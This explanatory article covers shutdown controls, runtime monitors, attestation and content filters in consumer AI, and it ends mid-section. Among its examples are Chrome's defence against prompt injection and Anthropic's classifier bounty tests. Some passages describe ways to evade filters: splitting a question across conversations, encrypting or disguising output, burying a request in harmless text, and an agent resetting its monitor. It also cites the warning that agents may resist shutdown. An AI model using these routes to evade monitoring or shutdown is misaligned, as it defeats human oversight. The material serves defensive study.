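# Tamper-resistant shutdown controls and runtime monitors in consumer AI software

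## What are these controls, and whom must they hold against?

Consumer AI software lets ordinary people use machine-learning models, mostly on phones and laptops. It includes chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the writing and image tools that now come with operating systems, and agents, which are assistants that can also take actions such as visiting websites or running code. The controls on this software include runtime monitors, shutdown mechanisms and remote attestation. A runtime monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block them. A shutdown mechanism stops the system, or cuts off someone's access to it, without needing the system's cooperation. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed report that lets a distant party check which software the machine is running.

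These controls are of little use if the person they restrain can switch them off. Engineers therefore try to make them tamper-resistant, meaning hard for some party to alter or disable. Which party depends on the product. For example, a locked setting that stops a thirteen-year-old may not stop the company that wrote it.

### One request, out and back

When someone asks a phone assistant to summarise a letter and the model runs in a data centre, there are five places to put a control: the device, its operating system, the app, the server of the company that runs the assistant (the provider) and the model.

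Only a few controls are circuits in the device itself. Apple's laptops and newer iPads have one for the microphone. According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, a sensor detects that the lid or case has closed and sends a signal through fixed logic, which cuts off the microphone within half a second. The next layer is the operating system, which determines which features are available to each user. According to Apple's instructions, a parent can use the Screen Time settings on an iPhone to block writing tools, image creation or the ChatGPT extension.

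The app's maker can add its own switch. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lets the user turn the AI component on or off at any time. It also includes a guard that allows the component to run only under preset conditions, and it lets a human expert approve or override the component's decisions in critical situations.

Most of these controls run on the provider's server. The provider can reject an account before processing its request, and can then filter the request itself. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a filter in Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that other companies use to build apps on OpenAI's models. Separate, smaller models trained to classify text rate both the prompt and the answer as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the prompt's rating is too high, the app receives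 an error instead of an answer.

If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which may decline to answer fully because its developer trained it to. In OpenAI's version of this, called safe completion, ChatGPT refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest with caution. The answer then goes back through the server's filter. Many apps stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. If Microsoft's filter detects a problem in a streamed answer, it cuts the stream at that point, so the user may see only the first part.

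In all of this, the phone trusts the server without checking it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a cloud service for AI requests too heavy for a phone, in which the phone encrypts a request only after confirming that particular machines hold valid certificates and are running software Apple has published. It encrypts the request so that only those machines can decrypt it. The equipment that routes traffic inside the data centre has no key and can read only what it needs to pick a machine. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.

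### When the model never leaves the device

If the model runs wholly on the phone or laptop, there is no server to filter the answer and no cloud operator to distrust. Apple considers this safer for privacy because users control their own devices, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and Apple keeps no privileged access. The device can still monitor content. For example, Apple's Communication Safety feature detects nudity, gore or violence in a child's photos and videos and offers guidance on the device. According to Apple's *Use Screen Time to manage your child's iPhone or iPad*, the company never gets access to the pictures.

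That monitor runs inside an operating system that Apple locks. By contrast, a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, onto an ordinary computer owns the model, the monitor and the machine that runs them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that the safeguards on such models are relatively easy to remove and that releasing the weights is irreversible. Suspending the person's account would not help either, because they don't need an account to run the model.

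Many products run partly on the device and partly in the cloud. Apple's assistant, for example, answers some requests on the device and sends others to the cloud, so the controls that apply can change from one question to the next without the user changing anything.

### Three controls for three questions

A monitor determines whether each output or action may proceed. A veto is its decision to block one before it takes effect. A shutdown mechanism is meant to ensure that someone can stop the system, even when it misbehaves in a way no filter was designed to catch. Remote attestation checks whether the software on a distant machine is what its owner claims it is.

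A control can answer one of these questions well and leave another unanswered. A server in Private Cloud Compute can prove that it runs a published release, but that proof doesn't show whether the model will give dangerous advice. A user of an app on Azure benefits from Microsoft's filter but has no attestation to confirm which filter is running, or whether one is running at all. A stop button doesn't help find the one bad answer in ten thousand.

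The controls depend on each other. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, points out that a report of what a machine is running achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) requires the party that checks the report to also hold some privilege that it can grant or withhold. Apple's phones, for example, refuse to send data to a machine that fails the check. In principle, a machine that cannot show that its monitor is in place could likewise be denied data or permission to run.

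### Six parties who might want a way round

The most obvious person these controls must hold against is the user. Children want more screen time, and some adults want answers that a filter blocks. OpenAI says it may warn account holders who try to bypass its safety filters, and may close their accounts if violations continue.

A developer, meaning a company that makes the product or part of it, can impose a control or be the party it must resist. Companies that build apps on Azure can adjust how strict the content filter is, but only customers whom Microsoft has approved may turn it off, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024) and a later Microsoft support answer. That control must hold against the app's developer. In Private Cloud Compute, the developer to be resisted is Apple itself. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which engineers normally use during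 an outage, so that its own staff could not read a user's request even in an emergency.

The cloud operator owns the machines. Until 2026, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own machines, so it was both developer and operator. It now also runs the service on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, which host its most capable server model, and Google is now another party that should not be able to look inside. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reported that the core security model had not changed, and Google Cloud (2026) wrote that the joint platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. Apple and Google both have an interest in saying so. The split may still help users. The Trusted Computing Group argues that collusion is less likely when the hardware vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies.

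Outside attackers range from criminals who steal an administrator's password to people who gain physical access to a server. Apple plans for an attacker of the second kind who can defeat some of the hardware's protections and perhaps read data as the machine processes it. It tries to make such an attack useless for spying on a chosen person, though it does not claim that the attack must fail. It keeps the user's identity out of the routing and lets only a few machines decrypt each request, so someone who broke into one server would see a small portion of all users' traffic and could not steer a particular victim's requests to that server.

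The controls must also hold against the model itself once it can act. Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. They define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. They advise developers to put those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Huawei already has a similar rule for consumer software. Its policy for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbids them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a process, since disabling these could trap a user inside the agent.

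The last group is governments, which are hard to defend against because they can act through any of the others. A state might compel a cloud provider to install altered software, which would then come from the proper source with the proper authorization. A state may also be the party that wants the control.

### "Tamper-resistant" against whom?

ChatGPT's parental controls show why a control described as "tamper-resistant" should specify whom it resists. A parent can link a teenager's account and set quiet hours, during which ChatGPT will not open. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager cannot change that setting while the accounts are linked. But either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. The teenager can therefore get around the quiet hours by unlinking. Only the notification protects the link, which may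 be enough in one family and worthless in another. The control offers no resistance to OpenAI, which wrote the feature and can change it.

Apple's Screen Time is stricter. For a child in a Family Sharing group, the parent must set the passcode on the parent's own device. Apple notes that certain settings cannot be turned off in some places, so the parent cannot turn them off either.

| Control | Who cannot get past it | What they cannot do | Who still can |
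|---|---|---|---|
| Screen Time passcode | The child | Change the limits | The parent, where local rules allow it; Apple, through the operating system |
| ChatGPT parental settings | The teenager, while linked | Change quiet hours and other managed settings | The parent; OpenAI; the teenager, by unlinking, which the parent learns of |
| OpenAI account suspension | The account holder | Use the account | OpenAI, on appeal or by its own choice |
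| Microphone disconnect | All software on the machine, and so any remote attacker | Listen while the lid is closed | Anyone who opens the lid |
| Azure's default filter | App developers without approval | Turn the filter off | Microsoft; customers it has approved |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's staff and the host's | Read a user's request | Apple could sign different software, but phones accept only releases that it publishes |

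The microphone control is the strongest of these against software. Apple built the circuit to hold even against programs with the highest privileges in the operating system, and against the firmware, the low-level code beneath it. It is also the easiest for a person to reverse, by simply opening the laptop. This design is right for a control that protects the device's owner, but it would be a poor one for a parental lock.

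OpenAI's account suspension, by contrast, must hold against the user. The user can appeal, but OpenAI decides the appeal and does not promise to restore the account. The suspension uses no cryptography because OpenAI owns the server and the user cannot reach the control.

### The parts these controls share

Where the party to resist does have its hands on the machine, designers fall back on a small stock of cryptographic and engineering ideas.

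A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whatever the file's size, and changing a single character gives an entirely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given fingerprint, and blind guessing would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. When a machine records the hash of a program before running it, engineers call the record a measurement. Apple, for example, publishes the measurements of all the code that Private Cloud Compute runs, so a phone can compare them with what a server reports. A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. The Trusted Computing Group says a hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

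A digital signature links a file's fingerprint, or hash, to a person or company. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature on the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. For example, a Private Cloud Compute server runs only code that Apple has signed. A signature is not evidence that the code is good, and a company can be pressured into signing bad code.

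Each check depends on another, until the series ends in something that everyone has to trust. This root of trust is usually a key that the manufacturer puts into a chip, with a certificate that authenticates it. Secure boot starts from the root and runs each further stage of software only if its signature is valid. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the root is the server hardware. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each machine, then inspects the machine again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process.

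A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter what happens inside. For example, a cloud company can host a "confidential" virtual machine, a simulated computer with encrypted memory, whose contents the company's operating system cannot read. With AI, the work moves from the main processor to accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, so the protection has to cover those chips too. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that a malicious host can still infer some of what happens inside from indirect traces.

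Tamper evidence is a weaker guarantee than tamper resistance. Someone can still alter a tamper-evident system, but not without leaving a trace that others can detect. For example, Apple enters every software release for Private Cloud Compute in a transparency log, a public, append-only record from which nobody can remove a release unnoticed. Tamper evidence is the main defence against a government that pressures a provider. The log cannot prevent a malicious release or guarantee that anyone will read the code, but it does stop an operator from installing such a release and then hiding it.

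Designers must also decide what happens when the control itself breaks. A fail-closed control stops the system, and a fail-open control lets it keep running. Apple's phones fail closed, sending nothing if they cannot validate a server's certificate. Azure's filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and includes an error message in the data returned to the app. The app's developer can check for that message and withhold the answer, but users will not know that filtering failed unless the developer has set the app to tell them. Failing closed also has a drawback, because a fault in the control takes the service down. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in large AI clusters, one false alarm from attestation can cause working hardware worth millions to be declared unfit for use.

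## How does a monitor veto an AI output?

A monitor can block an AI's answer or action only if it has to pass through the monitor first. Computer security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when many people began to share one computer and the system had to control each program's access to other people's files. Much of what they worked out applies directly to AI monitors.

### Three requirements from 1972

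In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's recommendations. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

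Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Without the third requirement, nobody could know that the monitor works correctly in every case.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware partly met them by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which he judged far too many to test completely.

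An AI output filter does no better. It can fail the first requirement, tamper resistance, even though it runs on the provider's server, where the user cannot edit it. The filter reads text supplied by the user or a web page, and if it is a language model, instructions hidden in that text may alter its verdict without any change to its code. Anderson's monitor compared a request with a list, so clever wording could not change the result.

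Azure's filter fails the second requirement whenever it goes down and lets requests through unchecked. Under Anderson's rule for such exceptions, any program the system exempts from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements as the monitor. By that rule, an app whose developer has Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off is part of the safety mechanism.

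A neural classifier cannot meet the third requirement because it can have millions or billions of learned parameters. Nobody can test every input, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible hundred-word messages. Testers can look for failures, as "tiger teams" did in Anderson's time by trying to break into systems. Anderson wrote that if a team failed to get in, the system's security was unknown, though he knew of no team that had failed. Likewise, if people who test an AI filter by attacking it find no failures, its security is still unknown.

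The monitor has two parts, a judge and a gate. The judge is a classifier that approves or rejects each answer. The gate is a short piece of code that releases an answer only if the judge approves it, and engineers can build one that meets all three requirements. A good gate ensures that every answer is judged before release, but the judge can still make mistakes.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

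Even a monitor with perfect judgement could not enforce every rule. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a monitor watches a program's steps and can only stop the program before a forbidden one, every rule it can enforce is a safety property, meaning a rule that some bad thing never happens.

The exact definition depends on whether a breach is beyond repair. Call a program's sequence of steps an execution. A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can put things right. In symbols, let Γ be the set of permitted executions, σ an execution, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if:

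σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is some i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

"The assistant never sends the user's card number to a stranger" is a safety property, because once the number is sent, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The assistant eventually answers every question" is not a safety property, because the answer could still come no matter how long the user has waited.

Schneider's argument is based on the information available to the monitor. The monitor observes only one execution, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on comparing several. If the program does something that only a later step would put right, the monitor has to intervene immediately, because it cannot observe future steps and the program might stop before taking that one. Any execution the monitor permits must therefore be acceptable at every point. Any intervention must also come after a finite number of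 steps. A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it also needs enough control over the thing it watches. For example, the rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing, and halting the program does not help the person who is waiting. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

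Schneider's simplest example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after reading a file. A version for an AI agent that handles private data needs only two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean".

| Current state | What the agent tries to do | Monitor's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Anything except read private data | Allow | Clean |
| Clean | Read private data | Allow | Exposed |
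| Exposed | Anything except send a message | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Send a message | Stop the agent | None |

An agent under this monitor can email a restaurant, then open the user's bank statement and add up the month's spending. If it then tries to email the total to the user's accountant, the monitor stops it, even if the user asked for that email. The monitor tracks only whether the agent has read private data, not what the message contains or who wants it sent, so engineers could verify it completely.

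It is hard to identify every action that counts as "send". Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep inside it, and that the rule holds only if its designer finds them all. For example, an agent in a web browser can send data by opening a web address that contains it. The monitor must also receive every step the agent takes, and the agent must not be able to write to the monitor's memory. Otherwise the agent could reset the state to "clean".

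A monitor may enforce a stricter rule than its designer intended, and the original rule will still hold. A monitor that forbids everything is safe, but it makes the software useless. Halting monitors are also easy to combine. If several watch the same program, a step goes ahead only when all of them allow it, so a company can add a monitor for payments without rewriting the one for private data.

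### Holding an action back

Stopping the program is a crude way to block an action. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. They used the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can do both.

In one example, customers in a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes some apples, the monitor holds that action back. If the customer then pays for the same number, the monitor releases both actions together. If the customer does anything else, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A monitor that could only halt would have to forbid taking apples before paying, so it would turn away honest customers who take the apples first.

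An edit automaton can enforce more rules if it is allowed to delay actions. Bauer and colleagues at first required the monitor to pass on every valid action as soon as the program attempted it. Under that requirement, edit automata watching a program that may do anything in any order could enforce only safety properties, like monitors that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker dropped the requirement in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) and kept two others. A monitor must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets out obeys the rule, so a filter that lets a harmful answer through is unsound. It must also be transparent, meaning that it preserves executions that already obeyed the rule, which a filter fails to do if it blocks a harmless answer.

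Edit automata that can delay actions can enforce more than safety properties. They can enforce rules that allow an execution to be invalid for a while and then become valid again, as when someone has taken apples but not yet paid. Ligatti and colleagues call these rules infinite renewal properties. Formally, an infinite execution satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its initial sequences of actions do. The monitor holds actions back while the execution is invalid and releases them once it becomes valid.

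A monitor cannot delay some actions in this way. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email. The monitor cannot simulate sending it, observe how the program handles the reply, and then send or block the real email, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Bauer and colleagues point out that edit automata are also harder to combine than halting monitors, because one may insert an action that another is meant to prevent.

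### From prompt to answer

Text filtering involves the same tradeoff between delay and control. A chat service can use a classifier to score a prompt before the main model starts. A veto at this point uses little computing time, and nothing has reached the user. But the classifier has to predict what the answer would contain from the prompt alone. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous together may come from a worried parent, and the right answer would be a safety warning.

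If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and an output classifier can score the text so far, perhaps every few dozen words. At first the classifier has little text to judge, and a safety leaflet and a set of dangerous instructions can open with the same sentence.

The service must also decide when to show the text. If it displays each piece immediately, it can cut the answer short, as Azure's filter does, but it cannot take back what the user has read. If it buffers the text until the classifier has cleared it, it can discard a bad passage before anyone sees it. The buffer turns the filter into an edit automaton, which can enforce more rules. For example, a rule might require every dose of a medicine to come with an overdose warning. An answer that gives the dose breaks this rule until the warning appears. A filter with a buffer can hold the dose back until the warning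 arrives, or add a standard warning itself.

A 100-word buffer delays the first words by two seconds if the model writes 50 words a second. If harm emerges over more than 100 words, the user can still see part of it. Holding back the whole answer prevents this, but the user then sees a blank screen until the model has finished.

A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the gate acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the harmless answers caught can far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

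If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 10,000 people in this example who did nothing wrong. A human reviewer could tell many of the cases apart, but not while thousands of users wait for a reply, so review suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to close an account. A third choice is fallback, in which the service sends the flagged request to a less capable model so that the user still gets an answer.

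Fallback resembles Simplex, a design from control engineering for machines steered by software. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which performs better but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can show keeps the machine stable within a known range of conditions. A small switching module tracks the machine's state and has to hand control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that range, because the simple controller cannot recover if the switch comes too late.

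A weaker language model is a poor match for that trusted controller, because nobody has shown that its answers stay within safe limits. The operator relies on the weaker model knowing less or being able to do less. This is a reasonable bet when the danger lies in rare expertise, such as help with a sophisticated cyberattack, but it does little about harms that need no expertise, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Switching models also doesn't allow recovery, since it cannot undo an answer the user has already read. The strongest argument for fallback is that false alarms do less harm. A person whose harmless question triggers one gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

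### How Chrome vetoes an agent's actions

An agent's actions are easier to intercept than a stream of words because each click, form entry or payment is a separate event. But they can also do more harm, because an action such as a payment takes effect outside the chat window. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described how Google's browser checks an agent built on its Gemini models. Google's main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which text on a web page, such as a product review, contains instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's own.

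Suppose the user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in a shopping cart. Before the agent reads anything, a gating function selects the websites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If the shop's page includes an advertisement from an unrelated site, the browser does not send the ad to the model. Google's first release had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

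A planning model then reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to cart". Meanwhile, another classifier scans the page for injected instructions and can block actions that result from them. The proposed action next goes to Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that judges whether the action serves the user's goal and either approves or vetoes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the raw page, so text an attacker puts on the page cannot reach it directly.

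An approved action may still need the user's permission. The browser asks for confirmation before the agent visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a later Google post aimed at businesses, Berschadski (2026) makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Berschadski does not explain what changed, so Parker's more cautious wording is the safer guide to how the mechanism works.

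After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries a new plan. If it keeps failing, it can hand the task back to the user. Schneider found that letting a monitor notify a program of a violation, instead of halting it, does not enlarge the set of rules the monitor can enforce. Notification makes the agent more useful, since one mistaken veto need not end the task, but it also gives a hijacked planner another try. If a critic missed 5% of bad actions, and its misses were independent, a planner with ten attempts would get a bad action through about 40% of the time. The defence therefore includes a firm limit on retries.

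Isolating the critic is a good way to avoid the weakness of filters that read an attacker's text. The attacker still has some influence, because the planner has read the page and chooses what to propose. An action can also match the user's goal and still do harm, such as buying from a fraudulent shop when the user asked for the cheapest headphones on the web. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler.

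Other parts of the design are closer to Anderson's idea. A fixed check lets the agent open a model-generated web address only if the address is already known and public, which blocks one hidden way to send out private data. The browser can also withhold content from sites that are not on the list, even if the planner requests it. A model still helps decide which sites belong on the list, so only the enforcement is fixed. Google tests the system with automated attacks and offers researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches, but neither post reports how often the critic is wrong.

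### A proof that depends on the rules

Some researchers want monitors that use no learned judgement. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule enforcement module that sits between an AI system and the equipment it controls. They claim provable safety even against an AI of unlimited intelligence that is trying to cause a catastrophe. Their main example is a self-driving car in which the AI cannot control the steering or brakes directly. It sends commands to the module, which checks each one against written rules and passes on a compliant version.

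The module can alter a command as well as reject it. If the AI outputs a steering angle too sharp for the car's speed, the module substitutes the largest angle allowed. If no version of the command is acceptable, it sends an instruction to do nothing. Experts write the rules in language close to ordinary English, and an interpreter turns them into exact, non-probabilistic logic. Wang and colleagues keep this logic simple so that engineers can test it exhaustively, which is Anderson's third requirement.

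Cryptographic signatures protect the module and its rules. The people who approve them sign both with private keys that never leave a special chip. The signing computers stay offline and can be switched off between signings. The car's controller will not load a module or rule file whose signature does not match. A group can also require several of its members to sign before a new rule takes effect.

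The proof combines these pieces. Since only a correctly signed module will load, the module that runs is the approved one. The same holds for the rules. So for any command c in any state s, the equipment receives rectify(c, r, s), the module's correction of c under the approved rules r. The last step uses an assumption that Wang and colleagues call H3, which says that there is a set of rules under which every corrected command is acceptable:

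rectify(c, r, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s), for every command c

It follows that whatever the AI sends, the equipment receives an acceptable command.

The first steps are useful because they show that an AI without the keys cannot swap in different rules, provided the cryptography holds and the underlying platform works. But the conclusion about harm depends entirely on H3, which is only the assumption that a good set of rules exists. The proof needs the set that people actually signed to be that one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that whether the rules are complete is not a technical question, and they leave it outside their analysis.

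For driving, the assumption is at least partly plausible, because a rule can specify speed, distance and steering angle. A module in consumer software could similarly enforce a daily spending limit, or refuse to delete files without confirmation. But it could not enforce "give no advice that would harm this person", because nobody knows how to write that as exact logic. A spending limit of £50 a day would also not stop the agent from spending £40 on something dangerous.

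Two other assumptions fit consumer products badly. Under H1, the AI and the equipment it controls are on physically separate devices, but a phone assistant often runs on the same phone as the apps and files it uses. H2 excludes physical attacks, but the owner of a phone or laptop can physically tamper with it. The prototype also relies on Linux to keep other programs away from the equipment. A valid signature does not rule out flaws in Linux that an AI could exploit at runtime, and Linux is far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too big to verify.

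In small experiments, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find routes across grid maps, with ten random maps of each size and ten attempts at each map. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on three-by-three grids, 70% on five-by-five and 10% on seven-by-seven. When the module checked each move and made the model retry any it rejected, the model succeeded every time. In other tests, an altered module failed to load, and the operating system blocked a program that tried to reach the equipment directly. These results show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about H3, because on a grid map the rule "stay on the road" covers everything that can go wrong.

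### What no filter can settle

Better rules would not remove every difficulty, because some limits are mathematical. Ligatti and colleagues' results apply only to decidable rules, meaning that a computer can work out whether any finite sequence of actions obeys them. Rules about what a text means or does may not be decidable. For example, a filter might have to block any computer program that would ever delete the user's files. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide this for every possible program.

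The theorem assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the filter must always give the right answer. A practical filter can relax either condition by running the program for a minute on an isolated machine, or by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless, which also blocks many good ones. Better still, the operating system can let the program run without permission to delete anything. It can routinely block an attempt to delete a file, even though no filter can predict in general whether a program will ever make one. This is a strong reason to check an agent's actions as well as its words.

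A monitor that judges each conversation by itself also cannot detect harm that arises only when several are combined. Someone could split a forbidden question into parts that are harmless on their own, ask them in separate conversations and put the answers together. Schneider found a similar problem with rules about information flow, which restrict what someone can infer about a secret from a system's behaviour. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the system would have produced if the secret had been different, but the monitor has access only to what the system did produce.

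The splitting problem arises only if the parts are acceptable separately and the person knows how to combine them. A provider can reduce it by treating everything an account does as one long execution, but this requires keeping more of the user's history and misses anyone who splits the work across several accounts or several companies' models. The provider can also block some of the harmless parts, but this denies them to people who wanted only those parts.

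Encryption limits filters in a different way. Wang and colleagues rely on 256-bit keys because trying every possible key would take far longer than the Earth will last. If a model encrypts its answer with a key that the filter lacks, and the cipher is sound, no feasible amount of computing will distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one of the same length. This assumes that the model can encrypt reliably and that the filter has no access to the text before encryption. A provider can respond by blocking any output its filter cannot read, but that would also block programmers who have a legitimate reason to work with encrypted data.

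## How well do deployed monitors work?

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. As an illustration, with numbers that describe no real product, take a million sessions of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is:

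99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

Raising a monitor's catch rate from 90% to 99% barely improves its precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting false alarms helps far more, and one way to do that is to add a second check that examines only the flagged sessions. Suppose the first check catches 99 of 100 harmful sessions but also raises 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 1%. If the second check keeps 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 94 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 48%, but the two checks together miss six harmful sessions instead of one.

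This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, so a harmless session that triggers the first is no more likely than any other to trigger the second. In practice, the same harmless sessions tend to trigger both, as when a nurse asks about lethal doses. If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be 3%.

A provider can estimate how often its monitor raises false alarms by reviewing the requests it flagged. The miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, is harder to measure because the provider doesn't know which unflagged requests were harmful. Most of the evidence on misses therefore comes from paying people to attack the system.

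### Classifiers trained from a written list

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has published detailed tests of its own monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers meant to keep people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list in ordinary English of what is allowed and what is not. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes sample questions and answers for each entry, and software translates, rephrases and disguises them to make more. The team trained one classifier on the prompts and the other on the answers, and can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining.

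The team mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field. An untrained person attempting a long technical process needs reliable help at almost every step, so a single answer is of little use.

The team used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security researchers, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model with no safeguards. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as the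 unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five.

One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because of a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and the software still went on to send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

The prototype was also far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons. On a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. This second version faced only automated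 attacks, not the bounty hunters, so the study doesn't show whether a usable system would withstand people as the prototype did.

### A cheap first look at everything

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses in the paired design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input filter missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which had no access to the question, could not interpret it. These attacks also made the model less capable. In one test on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced performance less.

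Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost half as much again to run as the old pair. To bring the cost down they arranged the checks as a cascade, in which a cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a short formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If ψ stands for those numbers at a given token, the probe estimates the chance of harm as:

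p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one medium-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

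The training labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, though a harmful answer may open harmlessly. The team gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so it was free to rate a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system blends the two raw scores:

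z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe with a classifier works because they make somewhat different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe's and classifier's scores were still not independent.

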